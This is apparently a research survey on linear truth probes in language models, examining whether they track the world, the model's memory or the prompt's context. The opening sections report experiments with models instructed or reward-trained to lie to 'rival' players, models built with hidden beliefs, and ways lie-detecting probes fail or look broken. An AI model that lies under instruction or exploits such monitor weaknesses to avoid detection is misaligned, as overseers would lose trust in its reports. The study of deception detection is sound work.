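The gap between the refitted and frozen probes was largest under the most forceful instruction to lie. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so validation on those trials did not reveal the gap. When both were tested on the same rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. How often the model lied does not explain the refitted probe's low score, because the model lied almost exactly as often (about 80% of the time) under another instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.998.

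### What the game leaves open

Unlike the ally-fitted probe, the mixed probe was trained on labelled rival trials, and it also had about twice as many examples (700 against roughly 350). Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may also have no labelled lies to add.

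A more important limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may simply read a copy of that text that attention has carried forward. The "truth" of this game is part of the context, and the model's memory of facts plays no role. The experiment shows that aliasing can make a truth probe look broken, but not whether ordinary truth probes follow memory or context.

Jayabahu partly addressed the worry about copying by testing a version in which the model must compute the bit. For example, the prompt gives 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and defines the bit as 1 if P holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe was reading a computed result. But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and gave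 allies the right answer 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie selectively about a computed bit failed.

This version also showed that results from a frozen probe can be misleading. In the reward-trained Gemma model, mixed probes that were fitted on the stated bit and then frozen had AUROCs as low as 0.282 on the computed bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Both results are worth reporting, because a frozen probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning, while a refitted probe tests whether the information is available along any direction.

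Even if a probe can read the bit, the model may not use it. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful.

### Correctness against the model's own judgement

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested a conflict without planting a fact in the prompt. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about maths and film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, then asked the model whether it believed a given answer was correct and kept only the confident judgements. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the question about belief.

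The informative cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted difference-of-means probes only to correctness labels in one subject and tested them on these cases in the other. In all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, the probes' scores tended to follow the model's judgement rather than correctness, ranking endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874 for that ordering).

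Lu's algebra matches the calculation with signals of 3 and 2 units. When a difference-of-means probe is trained only on cases where correctness and judgement agree, its result on cases where they conflict depends on the squared size of one signal minus the squared size of the other. But the training data for the probes in the eight tests included some conflicts, so a few such cases are evidently not enough to make a probe follow the intended label.

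Lu also gave all four combinations of correctness and judgement equal weight, which should cancel the direct contribution of judgement. The resulting correctness direction still had AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness in the other subject. All eight were below chance, so something systematic was reversing the ranking. Crossing the labels can therefore reveal that a probe fails, but it does not guarantee that a working probe exists.

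A model's judgement of its own answer is not quite the same as its memory, because the judgement could reflect how fluent or familiar the answer looks, and solving a maths problem takes more than recall. Lu's sample also consists of confident judgements on questions where the model wavered, so it cannot show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the world against what the model has learned, and labels based on the world did not produce a probe that followed the world.

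### Crossing world, memory and context

A better test would vary all three sources separately. For the statement "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model may recall Canberra or Sydney, and the entry in the prompt may name either. The table gives the scores for a probe that follows only the world and for the two probes from the worked example:

| Model recalls | Entry names | World only | *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.7 |
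|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canberra | Sydney | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Sydney | Canberra | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sydney | Sydney | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Most truth-probe datasets leave out the last two rows, in which the model is wrong. Each row also needs false statements, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Otherwise a probe that labeled every statement true would look like one that tracked the world.

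Researchers can assign contexts at random, putting either an accurate entry or a forged one before the same statement. They can't assign memories at random, and the facts a model gets wrong tend to be more obscure than the ones it gets right. A partial remedy is to use facts that some models remember correctly and others don't, so that the same statement appears among both the correct and the incorrect memories.

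Establishing what a model remembers or believes is difficult. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning did best, but Cooney notes that the verification favoured beliefs visible in that reasoning. For simple facts, asking the model repeatedly without any supporting text is a reasonable check.

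The training data should also vary the answer that the prompt calls for. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an "opposite day" prompt reversed a simple factuality probe, and then added that prompt to their fitting data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary probes failed when the user expected false statements, but that fitting on all the study's types of data together restored performance.

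The first test is of an ordinary probe, fitted on bare statements and then frozen, because its scores across the table show what existing methods track. A second probe, fitted on all the rows and tested on held-out facts, would show whether the activations contain a separate signal for each source.

Both need controls for the effect of adding any text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) scored each statement preceded by a relevant premise, an unrelated premise, random characters or nothing. They divided the shift from the irrelevant text by the shift from the relevant premise. If a forged entry lowered a probability from 0.8 to 0.3 and an unrelated passage lowered it to 0.65, the ratio would be 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. In that case, 30% of the apparent response to the forged entry could come simply from adding text.

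Researchers should report the results for each row, since an overall average can hide rows where the probe always fails. For example, a model might remember all the facts in a set of 100 statements, 95 of which come with an accurate entry and 5 with a forged one. A probe that always follows context would be 95% accurate overall but wrong on all 5 statements with a forged entry.

Each row also needs average scores alongside the AUROC. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3, a forged entry shrinks the gap between the average scores of true and false statements from 2 to 0.8. The AUROC remains 1.0 because the ranking has not changed, so the context would appear to have had no effect if the row gave only the AUROC.

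## What the probe reads when only memory is available

Researchers fit most truth probes on bare statements. This removes the influence of supplied context, but it can't show whether a probe tracks the model's memory or the world when the two agree. Knowing why a network trained only to predict text would separate true statements from false ones helps us judge which one a probe is likely to follow.

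### Why predicting text rewards a truth signal

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first falsehood can better predict the second.

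They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles whose annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the mentions were labeled false. Two mentions from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent (0.09% of pairs, against 0.044%). This is weak evidence, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a summit did not take place would count as false.

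To study the effect in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a tiny language. Every training example has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*, which stand for a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject *x* has one correct attribute, *g(x)*. Both attributes in an example are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. No wording marks an example as false, so the only clue to whether *y′* is correct is whether *y* is the right attribute for *x*.

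The value of this clue is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores the clue. It must then give *g(x′)* a probability of about ρ every time and spread the rest over the other attributes. A model that uses the clue can be certain after a true first half and spread its probability evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, using the clue lowers the average prediction loss by

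H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. That is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% of them are. The clue therefore keeps some value even when falsehoods are rare.

### How one layer can compute it

The simplest model in the study has a single attention layer, which averages contributions from the tokens so far, followed by a normalisation step that rescales the result to a fixed length. After training, each subject contributes its memorised attribute minus itself, and each attribute contributes the subject it belongs to minus itself. For "the capital of France is Paris", the contributions cancel:

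(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0.

For "the capital of France is Rome", they don't:

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome).

Four terms remain for the false statement, so its vector is longer than a true statement's. In the trained model, the contributions have unequal strengths, α₁ and α₂ for the subject terms and β₁ and β₂ for the attribute terms, so they cancel only partially. The squared length of the combined contribution is still smaller for a true statement, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

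Before normalisation, a linear probe cannot detect a difference in length, because its score is the sum of one part from the subject and one from the attribute. The scores of France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore add up to the same total as those of France–Rome and Italy–Paris. So no linear probe at this stage can score both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it, because the two totals would then differ.

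Normalisation allows a probe to separate true statements from false ones. The vector also has a component that is the same for every statement. In a simplified example, this component and each of the four terms left over for a false statement have length 1. A true statement's vector then has length 1, while a false one's has length √5, or about 2.24. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 leaves the shared component at 1 for the true statement but shrinks it to 0.45 for the false one, so a probe can tell them apart using this component alone. The same shrinkage weakens the evidence for the next attribute, making the model less confident in *g(x′)* after a false statement, which training rewards.

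This computation compares an asserted attribute with a memorised one, so the world affects the result only through what the model memorised. If the training text had usually named Sydney as Australia's capital, the two attributes would cancel for the statement naming Sydney but not for the one naming Canberra. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this consequence, and in their setup "truth" means the attribute that is frequent for a given subject. The signal helps the model judge how reliable the surrounding text is, which is different from deciding whether its own next sentence will be honest, the question that interests a builder of lie detectors.

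### Memorisation first, separation later

In a fuller version, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the network on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the examples true. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even when the first half of the example was false. A probe could not separate true from false examples until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when the separation appeared abruptly. The model's confidence after false statements fell at about the same time.

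The separation also appeared when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. That fits the hypothesis, since a truth signal doesn't help if there are no falsehoods. But in the simpler model, whose attention was fixed, a separation emerged from true examples alone, so it can also arise without that benefit. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

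The evidence from pretrained models is more mixed. Llama-3-8B gave the correct last word of a factual statement a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. Adding a difference-of-means truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct word more probable, even after false sentences. The model therefore responds to unreliable text roughly as the hypothesis predicts.

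Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. For each copy, they measured how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
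| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Here the two rise together, without the long delay seen in the small network. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer network therefore shows that text prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but it doesn't show how large models compute theirs. The comparison with memory is the part most likely to carry over to large models, because a model given a bare statement has nothing else to check it against.

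### From a match to a truth value

A sentence with "not" in it, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", is true when the two things it names don't go together. A probe that detected whether they go together would therefore rank false sentences of this kind above true ones, as the probes of Poulis and colleagues did in layers 4 to 10.

To find out what changes after those layers, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of two directions. One reverses its meaning between affirmative and negated sentences, and the other, more general direction separates true from false in both. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. A natural reading is that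 the model first looks up whether the city and country match and then takes the "not" into account, but they did not test whether it computes truth in that order.

Truth was much harder to read when the model had to compute something from the facts. For sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund," a probe fitted on the same kind of sentence reached an AUROC of 0.82, and a probe fitted on the same task with only two cities reached 0.57. Performance began to drop with lists of three. The greater length of these sentences may explain part of the decline, but they draw on the same knowledge about cities as the simple ones. For arithmetic, the truth of single sums became readable only in later layers, and probes fitted on them did much worse on sums with two or three operations. The truth direction is therefore most dependable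 for facts that the model can recall from memory.

The prompt can also affect a probe's direction and accuracy, even when it adds no facts. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and refitted the probes. For simple factual statements, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones, whereas probes fitted under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. Instructions also improved some kinds of transfer. For a probe fitted on single sums, the average AUROC on factual statements was 0.96 without instructions and 1.0 with them. But in some layers, probes fitted without the question did much worse on simple factual statements once it was added.

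### Errors that look like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined errors in models' own answers in order to separate what a model remembers from what is true. They gave two models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly.

Cheang and colleagues then divided the hallucinations by whether the answer relied on something the model had learned about the subject. "Chicago" would be an associated hallucination, because Obama's name often appears with that city in the training text. Answering that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland would be an unassociated one if the model had learned nothing about her. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far its predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers,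 they counted the hallucination as associated. LLaMA produced 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

For each kind of error, they fitted detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 more of each. These are the AUROC scores:

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
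| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All five detectors, including page views, which involve no activations, caught guesses far better than associated errors. Much of a probe's success on unsorted errors could therefore come from detecting that the model has little to recall rather than that its answer is false. The activations at layer 25 show a similar pattern. Activations for correct answers about different subjects pointed in widely different directions (an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction), and so did those for associated errors. Activations for guesses were closer together, at about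 0.5.

The sorting method makes some of this resemblance inevitable, because it picks out errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention measurements, but they point out that disrupting the activations of the subject or of the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, and their sorting used neither test.

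A model can also make an associated error when it has stored the correct fact. A model that answers "Chicago" may have stored Honolulu as Obama's birthplace but failed to retrieve it, which could explain why the best probe scored 0.69 rather than 0.5. If the weights held only the wrong city, the error would presumably be even harder to detect.

The problem is worse for popular subjects. Associated errors made up about 1% (1 in 95) of LLaMA's wrong answers on the least viewed subjects, but 29% (14 in 48) on the most viewed. A detector that had learned to spot ignorance would therefore miss a larger share of errors on the subjects people are most likely to ask about. Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After training on examples of one kind of error, LLaMA refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 33% of new associated ones.

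### Rewording a known fact

If a probe tracked the world, its output would not depend on how a statement was worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the statements into the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They then refitted their probes on the altered statements.

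Probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements. Their scores fell as the statements became less like the training text, which Haller and colleagues measured by perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts a text. Scores declined in every dataset and model family they tried, but the size of the decline varied greatly. On their measure, the slope was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and only −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Translating the statements lowered the scores sharply without raising perplexity.

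Haller and colleagues conclude that knowledge in these models is tied to surface form. Their results fit the comparison account, because a misspelt name makes it harder for the model to retrieve the fact it must compare with the statement. But typos can destroy information that any reader would need, and machine translation makes mistakes, so some of the loss may not reflect how the model stores facts. Negated sentences caused no measurable loss once the probe was refitted, which suggests that earlier probes failed on such sentences because of flaws in the probes, and that the activations still held the information.

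### Comparing the probe with the model's answers

A probe that reads the model's memory can beat the model's own answers only when those answers fail to express that memory. In the first version of *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues seemed to show that this happens often. They computed a difference-of-means direction from right and wrong answers to 50 questions and used it to choose among answers to new ones. Reported accuracy rose from 48% to 80% for Qwen-2.5-7B on a set of science questions, and from 28.7% to 80.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

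The comparison used only one measure of the model's output, the length-adjusted probability of each answer's text. This measure also reflects how common or fluent an answer is, so it can understate the knowledge the model would show if given the options and asked to choose. When Armstrong and colleagues used their direction to pick among answers the model had written freely, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. A later version of the paper, with 12 models, reverses the conclusion, reporting that the direction did worse than the best output-based baseline except on TruthfulQA.

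Other work from autumn 2026 also finds that probes add little over stronger baselines. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a detector that already used output information raised AUROC by 0.0289 for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.0016 and 0.0040, but the baseline was already close to the maximum. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions from features of the question, such as its topic. The probes predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better, and on obscure items they did 2.5 points worse. The paper attributes this to correctness being "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". Refusing to answer differs because the model has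 to make that decision itself.

A probe can still find information that the model's output doesn't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a test in which an ant follows a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. On short paths, the model's own verdict scored 0.59 and the probe scored 0.70. On paths too long for the model to follow, they scored 0.54 and 0.58, so the probe found almost nothing that the model had not worked out. When models wrote their answers normally, ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes.

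Even a probe that predicts correctness well may be detecting the model's confidence. *No Answer Needed* (2025) fitted a direction on activations taken before the model began its answer, to predict whether that answer would be right. Questions the model said it couldn't answer fell at the low end of this direction, below those it answered incorrectly. The paper therefore suggests that the direction may represent confidence. Confidence usually accompanies correct recall, but a model can be just as confident in a false answer, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

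### Belief as the target

A probe that can't detect false memories might still be a good guide to what a model believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief:

- **Accuracy**: it is right about facts that the model can be expected to know.
- **Use**: the model draws on it, as it would on a belief, when deciding what to output.
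- **Coherence**: its verdicts fit together, so that rating a statement as likely means rating its negation as unlikely.
- **Uniformity**: it works in the same way across subjects, so that researchers can read beliefs on topics where they don't already know the answer.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these criteria to linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. In large models the probes were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate. Training on varied data produced directions that held across subjects, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein had found weak evidence against such uniformity. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

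These findings are more favourable to probes than those of Cheang and colleagues, but the two studies don't contradict each other. If a model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, it could deny that Canberra is the capital and direct visitors to Sydney to see the national parliament. A probe that reported these beliefs faithfully would satisfy use and coherence. Of the four criteria, only accuracy refers to the world, and it applies to facts that the model probably knows. A good result on all four therefore supports the view that a probe reads the model's beliefs, including its mistaken ones. Coherence was only moderate, which suggests that current probes also pick up other things.

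### How far a probe can exceed the model

Estimates of economic statistics are the best evidence that a probe can recover more accurate information than the model reports. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted linear probes to language models' activations using a few dozen labelled examples. The probes' estimates were often more accurate than the text output, especially for less common statistics, and this held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

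But the labels add information about the world. If the activations for a county's name reflect whether it is rural or industrial, a few dozen labelled counties can show how those traits relate to unemployment. The fitted model can then estimate the rate in other counties, even if the language model never stored it. The paper also estimated some statistics without any labels for them, by transfer from other statistics that had labels. This is an advantage over asking the model, but it relies on patterns that many places share. Labels for fifty other countries' capitals would help much less with an isolated fact such as a country's capital.

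Altering a model's activations to correct its answers also works better when the model already knows the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly from those it consistently got wrong. They used other prompts with the same meaning to induce errors on the questions it could answer, then tried to correct errors in both groups by adding a vector to the model's activations. This reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% where it did not. Similarly, when Ying and colleagues altered activations along truth directions for particular subjects, the effects were minimal where the model had favoured the wrong answer, and the gains were largest where it was already confident in the right one.

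A probe can therefore help when the weights contain the right answer but the output fails to express it, or when the probe's labels reveal a general pattern. It doesn't help with an isolated fact that the model has learned wrongly. A model might still learn to favour a truth over a more common falsehood. If Sydney were named as Australia's capital mostly on pages full of other errors, and Canberra on reliable ones, the pressure that Ravfogel and colleagues describe might lead the model to group Canberra with the true statements even if Sydney were mentioned more often. Their artificial language can't be used to test this, because its correct attributes are also the most frequent ones. An experiment could test it by planting a falsehood in training documents of varying reliability.

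## What happens to the truth signal when a premise or document is added

If adding a premise or a document changes a frozen probe's score for a statement, the model must be representing the statement differently. Schouten and colleagues measured such changes for short premises. Later experiments used documents of up to several hundred words and answers based on a passage.

### A hypothesis and its premise

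Schouten and colleagues adapted a task from language-learning research in which people hear about a situation and judge whether a statement describes it accurately. In their version, a premise such as "December is during the winter for New York" comes before a hypothesis such as "In New York, days are shortest in December". A phrase around each sentence calls it correct or incorrect, so the prompt can affirm or deny the same premise. The probe reads the activation at the full stop after the hypothesis.

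The sentences came from two collections. EntailmentBank has school science questions, with true premises that a model may well have learned in training. SNLI has descriptions of pictures. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". The model cannot see the picture and has nothing about it in memory, so the prompt is its only source.

Schouten and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with and without instruction tuning (training on examples of following instructions). These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, which may produce different figures.

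Let p(h) be the probability that the probe gives a hypothesis on its own, p(h; q⁺) its probability after an affirmed premise, and p(h; q⁻) its probability after a denied one. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

If a probe read only what the model remembered about the hypothesis, the premise effect would be zero.

### Two consistent ways to treat a denied premise

An affirmed premise from EntailmentBank can't show whether the prompt or the model's memory matters more, because both indicate that the premise is true. A denied premise creates a conflict, as with the sentence about December, which the prompt labels incorrect but the model has probably learned is correct.

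One consistent response is to accept what the prompt says, which Schouten and colleagues call a conditional belief. If the prompt says a supporting premise is false, the hypothesis should then score no higher than it did without a premise. This is because P(h) is a weighted average of P(h | q) and P(h | not q), so if the hypothesis is more likely when the premise is true, it can't also be more likely when the premise is false.

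The other is to rely on the model's own view of the premise, whatever the prompt says about it. Schouten and colleagues call this a marginal belief. The hypothesis should then get the same score whether the prompt affirms the premise or denies it. (Strictly, averaging over whether the premise is true just gives back P(h), so a perfectly consistent belief of this kind wouldn't respond to the premise at all. A real model might respond because the premise reminds it of something relevant.)

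The errors E3 and E4 measure how far a probe departs from each of these responses. Let *x* be the effect of the denied premise as a fraction of the effect of the affirmed one:

x = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE.

The definitions then reduce to

E3 = max(x, 0) and E4 = |x − 1|.

E3 is positive when a denied premise moves the score in the same direction as an affirmed one, which shouldn't happen if the probe tracks the supplied context. E4 is positive when the affirmed and denied premises lead to different scores, which shouldn't happen if the probe tracks the model's memory.

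Suppose the December hypothesis scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after the affirmed premise, so that PE is 0.3. The errors depend on its score after the denied premise:

| Score after denial | *x* | E3 | E4 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.33 | 0 | 1.33 | takes the prompt at its word |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | a mixture |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | relies on the model's own view |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | consistent with neither |

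The two errors always add up to at least 1, so a probe that responds to premises can't avoid both at once. A low E4 is also ambiguous, because a probe that responded to the words of the premise but not to the word "incorrect" would give the same score in both cases, even if the model had no view of its own.

### Probes fitted without premises still respond to them

Schouten and colleagues fitted some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. The table gives average probabilities and errors for their logistic-regression probes on the smaller Llama 2, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. E1 is the size of the shift caused by scrambled premises, divided by the size of the premise effect. E2 is the same ratio for unrelated premises.

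| Data and fitting | Supported hypothesis: affirmed / denied premise | Contradicted hypothesis: affirmed / denied premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, without premises | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| SNLI, without premises | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
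| SNLI, with premises | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The probes fitted without premises still respond to them. On EntailmentBank, changing the premises from denied to affirmed raised the average score of a supported hypothesis from 0.59 to 0.78. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but insensitive to premises. Context moves statements along the same direction that separates remembered truths from falsehoods, so a probe fitted on bare statements doesn't measure memory alone.

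On EntailmentBank, E3 is low and E4 is above 1, so denying a premise mostly pushed the score the opposite way from affirming it. These probes leaned towards taking the prompt at its word, even when it denied a fact that the model had probably learned. (A supported hypothesis still averaged 0.59 after a denial, but these hypotheses are true and may score above 0.5 on their own.)

On SNLI, by contrast, the probe fitted with premises responded to a denied description with roughly 60% of the effect of an affirmed one, in the same direction. The probe fitted without premises even gave supported hypotheses a higher average score after a denial. Since the model had no stored information about the pictures that could override the prompt, it seems likely that any mention of children in water raised the score of "The children are wet". If so, a document that mentions a falsehood in order to correct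 it could raise the falsehood's score. But the wording of SNLI hypotheses also gives clues to their labels, and Schouten and colleagues think these clues affected the logistic-regression probe.

A line of random letters also moved the score about as far as a real premise did, with an E1 near 1. Fitting the probe with premises roughly halved this error on both collections. A larger model did not help. The equivalent EntailmentBank probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama, fitted without premises, had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45.

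The unrelated premises in EntailmentBank had some relevance, because the dataset's creators had picked them as potentially useful before rejecting them. But that can't explain the effect of random letters, or the similar results on SNLI, where the prompt said that the unrelated description belonged to a different picture.

The result is less damaging than it first appears because E1 and E2 don't measure the direction of the shift. Random letters may raise some scores and lower others, while real premises mostly move them in the correct direction. This would explain how the EntailmentBank probe fitted without premises could have an E1 of 1.04 and still classify 93% of hypotheses correctly after an affirmed premise.

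Schouten and colleagues conclude that current probes are too inconsistent to justify saying that a model believes whatever they score as true. The inconsistency could come from the probes or from the models. The probabilities that the smaller Llama gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect" were about as sensitive to irrelevant text as the probes were (0.96 for E1 and 0.90 for E2), so the probes are probably not the only cause.

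### Instruction tuning and altered premises

In OLMo's later layers, instruction tuning shifted the balance towards E4 errors, so the probes distinguished more sharply between affirmed and denied premises. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent claims in the prompt as true. This is plausible because such training rewards a model for acting on its prompt. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the effect could depend on the training data.

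Schouten and colleagues tested whether the truth direction plays a part in the model's reasoning by altering the premise's activations and measuring the effect on the hypothesis. In layers 8 to 14 of the larger Llama, they subtracted the truth direction from affirmed premises, which made the premises look less true. The probe's probability then fell for supported hypotheses, by about 10 percentage points at most, and rose for contradicted ones.

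The effect on a hypothesis went in opposite directions depending on how it was related to the premise. If attention had simply copied the altered signal from the premise to the hypothesis, all the hypotheses would have looked less true. The size of the alteration doesn't explain the result either, since a logistic-regression direction of the same length had a smaller effect than directions found by two other methods. The truth direction therefore seems to carry information that the model uses to work out what follows from the prompt, although an effect of 10 points is small enough that the model may also do this in other ways.

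### The truth vector with and without a document

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, used newer models and longer texts, and measured how a document changes the direction itself. For each statement, they wrote two prompts telling the model to support it and two telling the model to refute it. One prompt in each pair included a document. They recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt.

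When the statement is true, the supporting answer counts as true and the refuting answer as false. When the statement is false, the labels are the other way round. The truth vector is the difference between the two activations,

v = a(true answer) − a(false answer).

Each statement has one truth vector without the document, v₀, and one with it, v₁. The angle between them is

θ = arccos( v₁·v₀ / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₀‖) ),

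where ‖v‖ is the length of *v*. An angle of 0° means that the document leaves the direction unchanged, and 90° means that the two directions have nothing in common.

The relative magnitude compares the lengths of the two vectors. A value above 1 means that the document moved the activations for true and false answers further apart. The paper's formula squares the lengths, but its text describes a plain ratio of distances, so a value of 1.20 could mean that the vector is 20% longer or about 10% longer.

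Adarsh and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on statements from sources such as political fact-checks, film plots and legal bills. One collection, ConflictQA, pairs claims with documents that either agree with a model's memory or contradict it (counter-memory documents).

The angle followed a similar pattern in all four models. It was close to 90° in the early layers, dropped sharply to a minimum above zero in the middle layers, and then either levelled off or rose again. In Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral, the angle began to drop around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, the minimum came between layers 20 and 25.

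Adarsh and colleagues explain the pattern by the roles usually assigned to layers at different depths. Early layers mostly process the form of the text, so truth may have no stable direction there. Middle layers represent meaning, and the two vectors are closest together there. The late rise appeared with counter-memory documents and political fact-checks in every model except SmolLM. It may reflect a continuing conflict between memory and context, perhaps because some attention heads rely more on memory and others more on context.

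Documents that contradicted the model's memory consistently turned the vector further than documents that agreed with it. To check that this wasn't just an effect of adding text, Adarsh and colleagues replaced the documents with five kinds of random context, from strings of random characters to documents belonging to other statements. In the final layer of Llama, contradicting documents turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. The difference was 12 to 17 degrees for Mistral, 2 to 5 for SmolLM, and slightly below zero to 9 for Qwen. Agreeing documents turned Llama's vector from 10 degrees less to 2 degrees more than random text did.

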